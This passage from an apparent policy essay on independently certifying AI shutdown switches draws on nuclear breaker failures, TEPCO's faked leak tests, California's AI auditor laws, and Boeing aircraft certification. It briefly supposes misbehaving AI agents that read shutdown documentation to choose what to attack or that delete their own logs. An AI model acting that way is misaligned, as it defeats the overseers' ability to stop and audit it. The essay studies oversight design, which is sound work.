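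PSE&G had been testing the undervoltage attachment on one breaker each month, so each breaker's attachment was tested every two months. It also operated the breakers every week through their shunt attachments, but those tests gave no evidence about the automatic path. They may also have done some harm, since the staff listed operating the breakers more often than their designers intended as a possible contributor to wear. An AI firm could make the same mistake by repeatedly testing the shutdown command that an engineer types while its automatic monitor relies on a different one.

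The second breaker gave less protection than it appeared to. If two breakers each fail independently once in a hundred attempts, both will fail together once in ten thousand. But the Salem breakers had the same design and had both been poorly maintained, so if one failed, the other was much more likely to fail too.

### What changed after Salem

Before restarting, PSE&G agreed to test the automatic, shunt and manual trips before every startup unless it had done so within the previous 24 hours. If a maintenance measurement fell outside its limits, the company had to notify the NRC before correcting it, which gave the regulator a chance to see the fault before it was repaired. The new procedure also required sealant on certain bolts and an adjustment screw, so that nobody could adjust the attachment in the field without breaking the seal.

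PSE&G also wrote a formal procedure for reviewing trips. The reviewers had to collect the computer printout and recorder charts, interview the people involved, and document the cause. The operations manager could authorize a restart only if the cause was clear and all the equipment had worked as designed. Otherwise a review committee had to consider the event first. Dircks notes that operators were still not trained well enough to read every kind of printout, so the staff required an instrument specialist to read each one before restart.

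The equipment records also contained errors. PSE&G rechecked about 15,670 work orders that it had classed as unrelated to safety. It had misclassified 35 under its earlier practice, and another 132 lacked documentation. The error rate was low, and the staff found no significant effect on safety apart from the trip breakers, but a sample of a few hundred orders could easily have missed the one for the breakers.

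The NRC then applied the lessons to the rest of the industry. NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) gave operating plants 120 days to report, under oath, on how they reviewed trips, kept equipment and vendor records, tested equipment after maintenance, and kept their trip systems reliable. Plants with breakers like Salem's also had to make the automatic signal operate the shunt attachment. NRC's *Item A-9 ATWS* cites a federal rule on failures to trip that followed in June 1984.

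According to NRC minutes, W. Kerr questioned at a June 1983 meeting how a second, different trip system would fix a failure caused by poor maintenance and management. A second system would not fix the management, but a different mechanism is less likely to stick at the same time for the same reason. In 1992, the NRC told plants in *Supplement 1 to Generic Letter 83-28* that they no longer needed to do the life testing and periodic replacement of breakers that it had asked for in 1983.

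### A leak test with air added

The Salem printout was accurate when the computer made it, but Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, had test results that were false from the day of the test. In August 2002 the company disclosed suspected falsification of inspection records going back years. The case began when Kei Sugaoka, a former General Electric inspector, wrote to the Japanese government in 2000 about work he had done at the plant.

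By October 2002 attention had turned to the containment vessel of Unit 1, which is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Technicians test the vessel for leaks by filling it with pressurized gas, closing it, and calculating the daily leakage from the change in pressure. Secretly pumping in air during the test can hide a leak by replacing the gas that escapes.

TEPCO staff added air to the vessel while government inspectors were testing it for leaks in 1991 and 1992, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The magazine relayed a figure of 2 percent a day for the true leak rate, more than four times the limit of 0.45 percent. The manipulated result was 0.12 percent, which passed. If those figures are right, the staff were adding nearly 1.9 percent of the vessel's air per day.

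TEPCO's *Interim Findings of the Investigation Team* describes an investigation by five outside lawyers. Staff had injected the air through two of the plant's ordinary air systems, and in 1992 somebody had also placed a stopper board in a pipe beyond a leaking valve. The lawyers found no fraud in later leak tests on Unit 1 or in more than 200 tests elsewhere, but for the tests elsewhere they relied largely on surveys by TEPCO and the plant's manufacturer. TEPCO later dismissed one employee and punished eight others, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

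In early 2007, after the government ordered TEPCO to review its past data, the company reported nearly 200 falsifications at three nuclear plants between 1977 and 2002. In 1992, for example, staff faked test operations when an emergency cooling pump failed during a government inspection, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*.

Sealing the 1991 leak test result would have preserved the false number. An outsider could have confirmed years later that it was unaltered, and might have trusted it more as a result. To catch the trick, the inspectors needed to check what was entering the vessel, for example by closing and tagging the air lines themselves or putting their own meters on them. An AI shutdown drill needs similar checks, because a firm could move some copies of its agent to another account that morning and stop only those that remained. A dated record still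 helps, since it commits the firm to a specific claim about a specific day. In the nuclear case, the lawyers could identify and interview more than ten people involved in tests that were then about a decade old.

### Resident inspectors and physical seals

One remedy is to keep an inspector on site who does not work for the operator. The NRC normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each US nuclear plant. They have offices there and can go almost anywhere that employees can, and federal rules forbid the operator to announce their arrival unless they ask it to. A resident can read the control room log and watch a breaker test on the same day, which makes it harder for the operator to prepare specially for her inspections. She may also hear about problems that a test certificate would not mention, such as a valve that has been leaking for months.

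Resident inspectors, however, can check only a sample of what happens at a plant. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, down to its thin inner lining. The damage had developed over years while resident inspectors worked there. The inspectors at Fukushima were present for the leak test and still received a false result.

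The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It cannot keep an inspector beside every container, so its inspectors seal containers and install cameras in tamper-resistant housings. One common seal is a metal cap that encloses the ends of a wire. The agency records unique markings inside the cap beforehand, and an inspector later removes the seal and sends it to headquarters for comparison. Some newer seals use a fiber-optic loop and record the time of each opening. Cryptographic seals on digital records serve a similar purpose.

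A broken seal is evidence that the wire or cap has been opened or damaged since the inspector attached it. A forklift might have hit it, or a worker might have cut it to reach a leaking pipe. Inspectors cannot tell from a plain metal seal when it broke, who broke it, or whether anything left the container. Camera images may show some of this if the lights were on and the lens had a clear view. Otherwise inspectors have to measure the contents again, because they can no longer rely on their earlier measurement.

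In December 2002 North Korea removed seals and disabled cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, then expelled the inspectors. The IAEA knew immediately that it could no longer account for some 8,000 spent fuel rods, but it could not tell from the broken seals what became of the plutonium in the rods.

An intact seal is evidence that nobody opened the closure, if the seal is genuine and the container has no other way in, but it does not show that the contents were correct when the inspector closed the container.

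### How an AI service differs from a reactor

Salem's breakers changed little from year to year, so a failure at one plant was useful evidence about others. AI services change faster and differ more from one another, so an AI firm may learn very little from another firm's results, and reactor test intervals are a poor guide to how often AI services should be tested. The rule about testing before each startup applies better to AI and resembles the invoice firm's test after each release.

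Problems are also easier to detect in a reactor. The NRC's model specifications give 109 percent of rated power as a typical setting for one automatic shutdown, and instruments can measure power continuously. No comparable number exists for an agent misusing its access. When OpenAI's staff received an alert on June 27, they had to judge what it meant. A reactor also cannot learn the date of its next test and behave differently that day.

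A reactor trip has a single physical aim, to get the control rods into the core. A safe shutdown also requires cooling, because radioactive decay keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. The reactors operating at Fukushima Daiichi tripped during the March 2011 earthquake, but three cores melted after the plant lost power and cooling. An AI firm has to decide what counts as safe for each service. Stopping an agent halfway through moving customer records could leave some of them in neither database, so it might be safer to block new work and let the transfer finish.

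The invoice firm may also have no equivalent of the two breakers that every reactor shutdown passes through, because its switch does not reach its customers' copies or the published weights.

The firm could borrow the principle that a reactor's control rods drop when power is lost. Its agents' passwords could expire after five minutes unless a separate program renewed them. If a new region had no connection to that program, its agents would lose access to the bank soon after they started, and the April gap would become an outage that somebody notices. However, a brief fault in the renewal program would stop every payment. After two or three such faults, the firm would be under pressure to extend the expiry to a day, so the certificate would need to say that changing this setting voids it.

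## Who does the certifying, and how independence is kept

If the firm extends the password expiry from five minutes to a day, someone has to notice and withdraw the certificate, even though the firm would prefer that nobody did. A certifier is more likely to act if she can check the setting herself and won't lose her income by objecting.

The firm's own staff could do the certifying, as could an outside auditor hired by the firm or a private verifier that the state licenses and requires firms to use. Another option is an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company for an extended period and sees its staff and systems from day to day. The certifier could also be a government inspector, who works for a public agency and has a legal right to enter.

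| Certifier | Access | Who pays | Who can dismiss the certifier | Who answers for a wrong certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own staff | Everything | The firm | The firm | The firm |
| An auditor the firm hires | Whatever the contract allows | The firm | The firm | The auditor, mainly to the firm |
| A licensed private verifier | A minimum set by law | The firm, perhaps through the state | The state, by revoking the license; also the firm, if it does the hiring | The verifier, who could lose the license |
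| An embedded evaluator | Daily contact, within agreed limits | The company, a donor or the state | The company, unless a law prevents it | Unclear without a contract or law |
| A government inspector | Whatever the law compels | Taxpayers, or fees on the industry | The inspector's superiors | The agency, more often politically than in court |

A firm that certifies its own system can rely on the staff who know it best and keep its secrets in-house. That may be enough for an agent that sorts office mail, but outsiders have reason to want a second opinion on anything more dangerous. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's two new laws on AI auditing, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Honest staff can also be wrong about their own systems, as Anthropic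 was when it first explained why its models had attacked real targets.

A hired auditor is freer to doubt the firm but has to think about the next contract. Suppose she charges $50,000 for a certificate and the firm renews every six months. Over five years the client is worth $500,000 to her. Refusing a certificate once could cost her most of that, so she has a financial reason to approve the firm even if nobody bribes her.

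A company can pay for an inspection without controlling it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, but a company that dislikes the resident inspector at its nuclear plant still has to pay.

### California's two laws

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which made California the first US state to regulate who may audit AI, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Most of the duties the laws impose have yet to begin. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026) contain the texts and their earlier drafts.

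AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law.

Registered auditors may not take on an audit if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count. Auditors may not assess their own work, so a consultant who designed the invoice firm's switch could not certify it. They also may not assign anyone to the audit who, within the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit.

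The rule about moving the other way, from auditor to client, is weaker. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore apply to the client as soon as the audit ends, and may already have that in mind while doing the work.

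The auditor must give the client a signed and dated report covering the scope, the results, the evidence for them, and any material gaps in what the auditor could see. The auditor must also keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years. Investigators may find this the most useful rule in the law, because it puts a copy of the evidence outside the client's control.

The audit report goes to the client, and neither law requires the client to publish it. A firm that fails one audit can hire another auditor and show people only the second report.

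AB 1405 also probably would not cover every shutdown certificate. If no state law requires the invoice firm to have a switch, an audit of the switch is probably not a covered audit, and the rules on independence and record-keeping would not apply. But California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an audit of a switch promised in the framework would arguably be covered.

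SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors, who can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to be designated as independent verification organizations. Applicants must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the measures and methods for those assessments. They must also submit their qualifications and proposed methods.

In developing the criteria, the agency must consider whether a verifier employs people with enough technical skill, manages its conflicts of interest, and operates and is managed independently of the company it assesses. The company may pay the verifier market rates, but neither whether it pays nor how much may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a passing grade, but the verifier could still have an incentive to please a company that might pay it another $50,000 in September.

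The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses, among other things. Each verifier must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on funding changes relevant to its independence.

SB 813 does not require a company to hire one of these verifiers, or to undergo any audit, before it can run an AI system in California.

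California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 18, 2026) shortened the deadlines. The agency now has until May 1, 2027, instead of January 1, 2028, to publish the application requirements and criteria for verifiers. It has until December 1, 2027, instead of January 1, 2029, to set up the auditor registry, and must then begin issuing registration numbers. The order does not change when the ban on unregistered auditors takes effect, so the registry could be open for 13 months while unregistered auditors keep selling audits.

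### Liability for a wrong certificate

Early drafts of SB 813 gave certified developers much more legal protection than the enacted version does. Under one draft, a developer whose system was certified when somebody was injured had an affirmative defense, a ground on which it could defeat the claim. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut with evidence. In the enacted version, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

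The change probably makes verifiers more honest, because developers have less to gain from finding a lenient one. It also gives developers less reason to buy an audit that no law requires, although Mondaq notes that such an audit can still help reduce their liability.

The main penalty for certifiers in the two laws is professional. The agency can end a verifier's designation, or remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, it must give them written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants answer to the state's accountancy board instead.

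Neither law gives injured people a new right to sue the certifier, so they would have to rely on older case law. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that an auditor is liable for a negligent audit mainly to the client, though people the auditor meant to influence may have a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Physical injury may be treated differently. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval.

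A supplier who loses money because of the invoice agent looks more like an investor in *Bily* than like the woman who wore the shoes. The certificate could remove some of the doubt by naming the people entitled to rely on it. The certifier would presumably respond by charging more, testing more carefully, or refusing to name them.

### Letting the state choose the verifier

In November 2026, California officials recommended much stronger rules in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency prepared with outside experts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the document, relaying a report by Anadolu Agency. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature acts on them.

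Under the proposal, the state would set baseline standards and require large developers to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures. UA.News reports that they would have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. Regulators would therefore see a bad result even if the developer then hired a different verifier.

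CalMatters reports that the state could revoke the license of a verifier that lacked independence or technical skill. The group also recommended that California consider having officials assign evaluations to verifiers, so that AI companies no longer choose who examines them.

Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the labs would keep working with them. An auditor who worked for free would still face this pressure, because the lab could decline to invite her back. Banning bonuses for good results therefore would not remove it, but having the state assign auditors might.

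The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published it in 2013. Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors falsely passed far fewer plants, and the plants then polluted less.

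The researchers changed all of this together and later added bonuses for accuracy, so it's hard to know how much the random assignment achieved by itself. A second technician can also repeat a smokestack reading more easily than a certifier can repeat a shutdown under the same conditions. Still, the experiment is decent evidence that auditors behave differently when the client cannot replace them.

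A state that assigns the work becomes the customer verifiers need to please. If officials want to look tough before an election, or want an important employer to stay in California, a verifier may sense it. Government inspectors face the same pressure more directly. Officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press account in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This does not show that anyone changed a finding, but a company that has fallen out with the administration would have reason to worry.

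An independent body could stand between AI companies and the government. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes one that would accredit evaluators and provide funding. Any such clearinghouse would need money that neither the companies nor a hostile government could cut off at short notice, which is difficult to arrange.

### How much the certifier has to see

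An independent certifier can still be wrong if she sees only what the firm shows her. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer justifies. The last column below applies these levels to the invoice firm.

| Level | Basis for the auditor's conclusions | What it might involve for the invoice firm's switch |
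|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mostly about one system | Watch a drill and check it against the firm's list of copies |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader view of the company | Compare the list with cloud bills and the bank's login records; interview the on-call staff |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, across the relevant systems, processes and risks | Search all the firm's accounts for copies and monitor changes continuously |
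| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Establish that the firm has no hidden copies anywhere |

Auditors get more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This can include the model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Many of the contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies and so have an interest in demand for audits, which makes their admission that nobody can yet deliver the top two levels more credible.

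A shutdown certificate needs at least AAL-2. At AAL-1, the certifier could watch a perfect drill on April 15 and miss every copy in the new region because they were not on the firm's list. She would probably find them if she had the cloud provider's bill.

Even at AAL-2, the certifier could not rule out cheating by a determined firm, which might rent machines under another company's name. TEPCO's staff cheated in a comparable way with government inspectors on the premises. But the certificate covers only a fairly narrow claim, and the firm doesn't control the cloud provider's records or the bank's. If both sets of records match the list, it becomes quite hard to hide a copy that can pay invoices. A developer that owns its data centers is harder to check because no cloud provider bills it for them.

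Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions fail, much like the last row of the firm's form. The certifier therefore needs continuing access to a few things, such as the list of regions and the expiry setting, which a single visit in March will not provide.

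### Evaluators inside the company

The most direct way to give outside evaluators continuing access is to embed them in the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Days later, Newsom's order directed officials to study whether California should require all large frontier developers to host designated verifiers on site for periodic audits and evaluations.

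An evaluator at OpenAI on June 27 could have recorded the alert, the on-call staff's advice and their reasons that same day. METR had to reconstruct those weeks afterwards.

The pledges let the companies set the terms. METR's heavily redacted assessment at Anthropic in October is the best indication so far of how outside scrutiny has worked since the pledges. But it concerned how much AI was speeding up research, so it provides little evidence about any off switch. Without a law, a company can also end an arrangement that becomes uncomfortable. A fixed term would help, as would giving the evaluator the right to publish that she has left and when.

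Even an evaluator whose position is secure may come to see things as her hosts do. After a year of eating lunch with the engineers and hearing about their deadlines, she may accept their explanations more readily than an outsider would. The NRC limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant, partly for this reason. AI companies could rotate evaluators too, but they would lose each one just as she had learned where everything is.

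The engineers will also ask the embedded evaluator for advice. If she helps them repair the switch, she shouldn't later certify it. Under AB 1405, a registered auditor could not certify a control she had materially designed. One sensible arrangement is for the evaluator to collect evidence and somebody else to sign the certificate.

### Staff and secrets

There may not be enough competent certifiers. If a shutdown certification takes three people ten days and each firm needs two a year, each firm requires 60 person-days of work a year. A certifier who works 220 days a year could then cover fewer than four firms, and a thousand firms would need about 270 certifiers. These figures are invented but probably not too high, since they leave no time for watching monthly drills.

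Rules on independence make the shortage worse. The people who best understand a frontier developer's systems often work for that developer or have just left, and AB 1405 bars some of them from its audits for a year. A state that needs certifiers quickly could license people who know little beyond how to fill in the form. It could also let the companies' own employees do the work on its behalf, as the US aviation regulator did with Boeing.

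The shortage should be less severe for shutdown than for other kinds of AI evaluation. Testing whether a model could help design a weapon takes rare expertise, but checking that a password has stopped working or that a cloud bill matches a list is ordinary work for a systems engineer, and software can do some of it daily. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors with different skills form consortia or subcontract, which would let a few AI specialists advise a larger number of engineers. They also propose tiered accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the body that has overseen US accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Its power to revoke accreditation would give some protection against unqualified auditors.

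Companies will object that a certifier is a security risk, and they have a point. The firm's form lists who can order a stop, how they prove who they are, and which login service has to be working. A thief could use it to shut the firm down on payday, and a misbehaving AI agent that read it would learn which service to attack. A certifier with thirty clients would hold thirty of these forms, and a state office that received unredacted findings would hold more.

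Most of this risk is manageable because the certifier can review evidence that the switch works without having the power to use it. She can watch an engineer give the command and read the sensitive pages on the firm's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The firm can publish a short certificate and restrict access to the full one. A company could still use security as an excuse to withhold whatever embarrasses it. SB 813 requires a verifier that redacts its annual report to describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. A similar rule for certificates would at least let an investigator see later what the firm had withheld.

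### When a certificate reassures too much

TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, is a discouraging precedent for voluntary certification. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites have more to gain from a seal than well-known sites do, and TRUSTe's requirements were not strict enough to keep the dubious ones out. The Federal Trade Commission later alleged that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised, and TRUSTe settled in 2014.

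SB 813 could attract the same sort of customer, since companies choose whether to seek verification. The agency must state on its website that publishing its criteria does not endorse any AI system, but a supplier who sees a badge on the invoice firm's home page is unlikely to look for the disclaimer. Edelman found that a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements did slightly better, so making certificates harder to get may be part of the remedy.

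The wording of the badge matters too. From a badge that reads "Stopped all 340 known copies in 3 minutes 40 seconds on March 1; cannot recall payments the bank has accepted", the supplier can tell whether his money is at risk, though it is less attractive on a home page than "Independently verified kill switch". The certifier should also publish refusals and withdrawals on a page the firm can't edit. Otherwise the firm might still have the badge on its home page on April 20, ten days after the certificate lapsed.

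## Aviation: certificates, maintenance records and flight recorders

Every US airliner displays an airworthiness certificate near the cabin or cockpit door. The certificate normally has no expiry date, but it is valid only while the airline maintains the airplane according to the rules, so it could stay on display long after it had become invalid. An investigator needs the underlying records to find out what condition the airplane was in on a particular day.

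### From an approved design to one airplane

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an airplane design after the manufacturer shows through analysis and testing that the design meets the safety rules. One type certificate can cover thousands of airplanes. A production certificate allows the manufacturer to build copies under an approved quality system. Each finished airplane then receives its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

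After delivery, the airline's mechanics record each job, and an authorized person signs a release before the airplane carries passengers again. The signer confirms that the work followed the airline's manual and that no known defect makes the airplane unsafe, but vouches for the airplane's condition only as far as that job is concerned. If a mistake in the work could endanger the airplane, someone other than the mechanic who did the work must inspect it.

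An airline may fly a plane with certain equipment broken if it records the fault and accepts restrictions. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the accident, gives an example. At the time of the accident, the jet had a fuel pump awaiting repair, and the airline was keeping it off certain extended-range routes. If part of an agent's shutdown switch failed, an AI firm could similarly record the fault and limit the agent to small payments until engineers fixed the switch.

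When a defect may affect many airplanes, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect or repair them. Airlines must record when and how they complied.

Investigators rely mostly on maintenance records to establish an airplane's condition on the day of an accident. The type certificate describes the design the airplane should have matched, and the airworthiness certificate gives them a starting point. From there they follow the signed releases, open defects and completed directives up to the last flight. If someone did a job without recording it, their reconstruction may be wrong from that point on.

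### The Boeing 737 MAX

On March 8, 2017, the FAA approved the first 737 MAX by amending the type certificate of a design it had first certified in 1967. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of that design, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two airplanes.

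The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

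The pilots had an override and an off switch. Thumb switches on the control column reversed MCAS's movement of the tail, although MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot let go. Two cutout switches disconnected the electric motor that MCAS used. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew on the same airplane used the cutout switches and landed safely, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times with the thumb switches but never used the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew did use them, but the airplane was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They apparently turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

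The cutout switches would have worked if a certifier had tested them on the ground. But Boeing's safety case also depended on pilots recognizing the problem and reacting within about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also left any explanation of MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA staff who agreed to this did not know how much more powerful MCAS had become during development.

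Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA as a function that worked only at high speed and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests, it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA engineers still had the earlier version in mind, and the agency had delegated much of the assessment to Boeing.

US law has long allowed the FAA to authorize a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf, because the agency cannot review every detail. These employees know the airplane well, but the manufacturer pays them. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists conflicted representation and a culture of concealment among the five main factors the committee identified.

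Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee's staff replied that if a compliant airplane could crash twice in less than five months, the rules needed fixing. That seems right, because the certifiers had checked the airplane against wrong assumptions about pilots, and checking more carefully against the same assumptions would not have helped much.

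Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, part of a large spending law. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a crew command, including how it can fail. The FAA approves each of the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids managers from interfering with their work. Before the FAA delegates findings about critical design features, it must check the underlying assumptions about human behavior. The law still allows delegation but makes it harder for a company to certify a powerful automatic function that the regulator does not understand.

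### Four missing bolts

The Alaska Airlines jet was also a 737 MAX, and it had been in service for eight weeks. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the left side of the cabin as the jet climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the seating layout did not require. All 177 people on board survived, eight of them with minor injuries. Investigators found none of the four bolts that should have kept the plug from sliding upward.

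Alaska's maintenance records contained no work since delivery that would have required anyone to open the plug, so investigators turned to the factory. Boeing's rules required a "removal record" whenever someone disturbed a finished installation. The record would have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and called for an inspection. Boeing had no such record for the plug either, but someone had opened it. Investigators reconstructed what happened from other evidence:

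| September 2023 | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A contract mechanic signed that he had replaced damaged rivets beside the plug, but Boeing found them painted over | Repair records |
| 17, 6:15 p.m. | Managers discussed access to the rivets and noted that any removal would need a record first | Boeing's work tracker |
| 18, 7:00 a.m. | A mechanic was opening the "door" | The same tracker |
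| 19, 5:09 p.m. | The plug was still open | Messages, photographs and other records |
| 19, 6:39 p.m. | The plug was closed, with bolts missing from all three visible positions | A photograph in a text message |
| 20 | An inspector approved the finished job without looking at the airplane | Installation record and interview |

The mechanic said he had confused the airplane with another one. The inspector had checked that the steps for the rivet repair were signed off, but there was no step for the bolts because no one had recorded their removal.

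Evidence from the plug supported this account. Faint marks from washers suggested that workers had once installed the upper bolts, but the bolt holes lacked the damage that bolts would have caused as the plug tore loose.

Alaska's records had no entry for opening the plug because nobody there had opened it, while Boeing's had none because somebody had opened it without writing it down. A missing entry is therefore good evidence that work wasn't done only if people reliably record their work. Since 2018, Boeing had documented 62 cases of workers opening or removing door plugs on 28 airplanes, so they evidently followed the rule at least some of the time. But nobody can count the unrecorded cases by searching the records.

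Boeing's instructions for removals probably made omissions more likely. They ran to more than 50 pages and explained in more detail when a record was unnecessary than when it was required. Boeing had substantively revised them 11 times in ten years. The only door worker experienced in opening plugs was on leave that day and the next. An AI firm could easily end up with similar instructions if it added an exception to its change rules every time an engineer complained.

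No one who spoke to investigators said they knew who had opened the plug. Security video might have shown who did, but Boeing kept it for only 30 days, and the accident happened more than three months after the plug was opened. The FAA's policy was to destroy records of compliance investigations five years after closing them, although Boeing's trouble with the removal process went back at least ten years. The NTSB recommended that the FAA keep older records and give its inspectors access to them.

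The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX airplanes in 2019, so it issued this airplane's certificate itself. But an independent certifier would have had little chance of finding the missing bolts when the airplane was ready for delivery, because interior panels already covered the empty bolt holes.

The response after the accident was much better. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency directive that grounded 171 airplanes with the same kind of plug until operators had inspected them. By January 31, operators had inspected all but four, and every inspected airplane had its bolts. The FAA could ground these airplanes because it knew which ones had the part and who operated them. No regulator has a comparable list of AI services that share a faulty shutdown component. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to identify and shut down the last saved version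 in one family of its own models.

### What flight recorders add

A flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions, while a cockpit voice recorder stores conversation and other sounds. Investigators use both recorders to learn what happened during a flight, and they use certificates and maintenance records to learn the airplane's condition before takeoff. The Alaska data recorder recorded the loss of pressure at 5:12:33 p.m., but it had no sensor on the bolts.

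The two kinds of evidence can be more useful together. The airplane also had a quick access recorder, which airlines use for routine monitoring. Boeing engineers used its readings from the last nine flights to estimate how much the airplane's motion had reduced the plug's effective weight. The results helped explain how an unbolted plug could stay in place for 153 flights and then come out on the 154th.

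Crash-protected recorders keep their memory in an armored unit, usually near the tail. The usual standard requires the unit to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100 degrees Celsius. A beacon helps searchers find it underwater. An AI agent's log is more likely to be deleted by the agent, or lost when an engineer rebuilds the server, than to be destroyed physically, so a copy on a separate system that neither can alter would protect it better than armor.

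The voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines jet was undamaged but had recorded over the accident. It was designed to keep at least the last two hours of sound, and it kept running while the airplane stood at the gate with the power on. The jet landed at 5:27 p.m., but the earliest surviving sound dates from 6:31. Under the airline's manual, the crew was supposed to cut power to the recorder as soon as possible, but nobody did so before roughly 7:12 p.m., when it recorded over the moment the plug came out.

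The lost recording might have explained why the captain and a flight attendant could not hear each other over the interphone. Overwritten recordings have hampered more than 20 NTSB investigations since October 2018. Alaska Airlines has since made dispatchers, maintenance controllers and other ground staff responsible for saving the recording too, so that saving it no longer depends only on the pilots, who have just dealt with an emergency.

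The NTSB asked for 25-hour voice recorders in 2018, and Congress required them in 2024. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) set the rule for new aircraft. The rule applies to commercial aircraft built on or after May 16, 2025, that can carry 30 or more passengers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026). Airlines have until 2030 to refit older aircraft, including the type in the Alaska accident.

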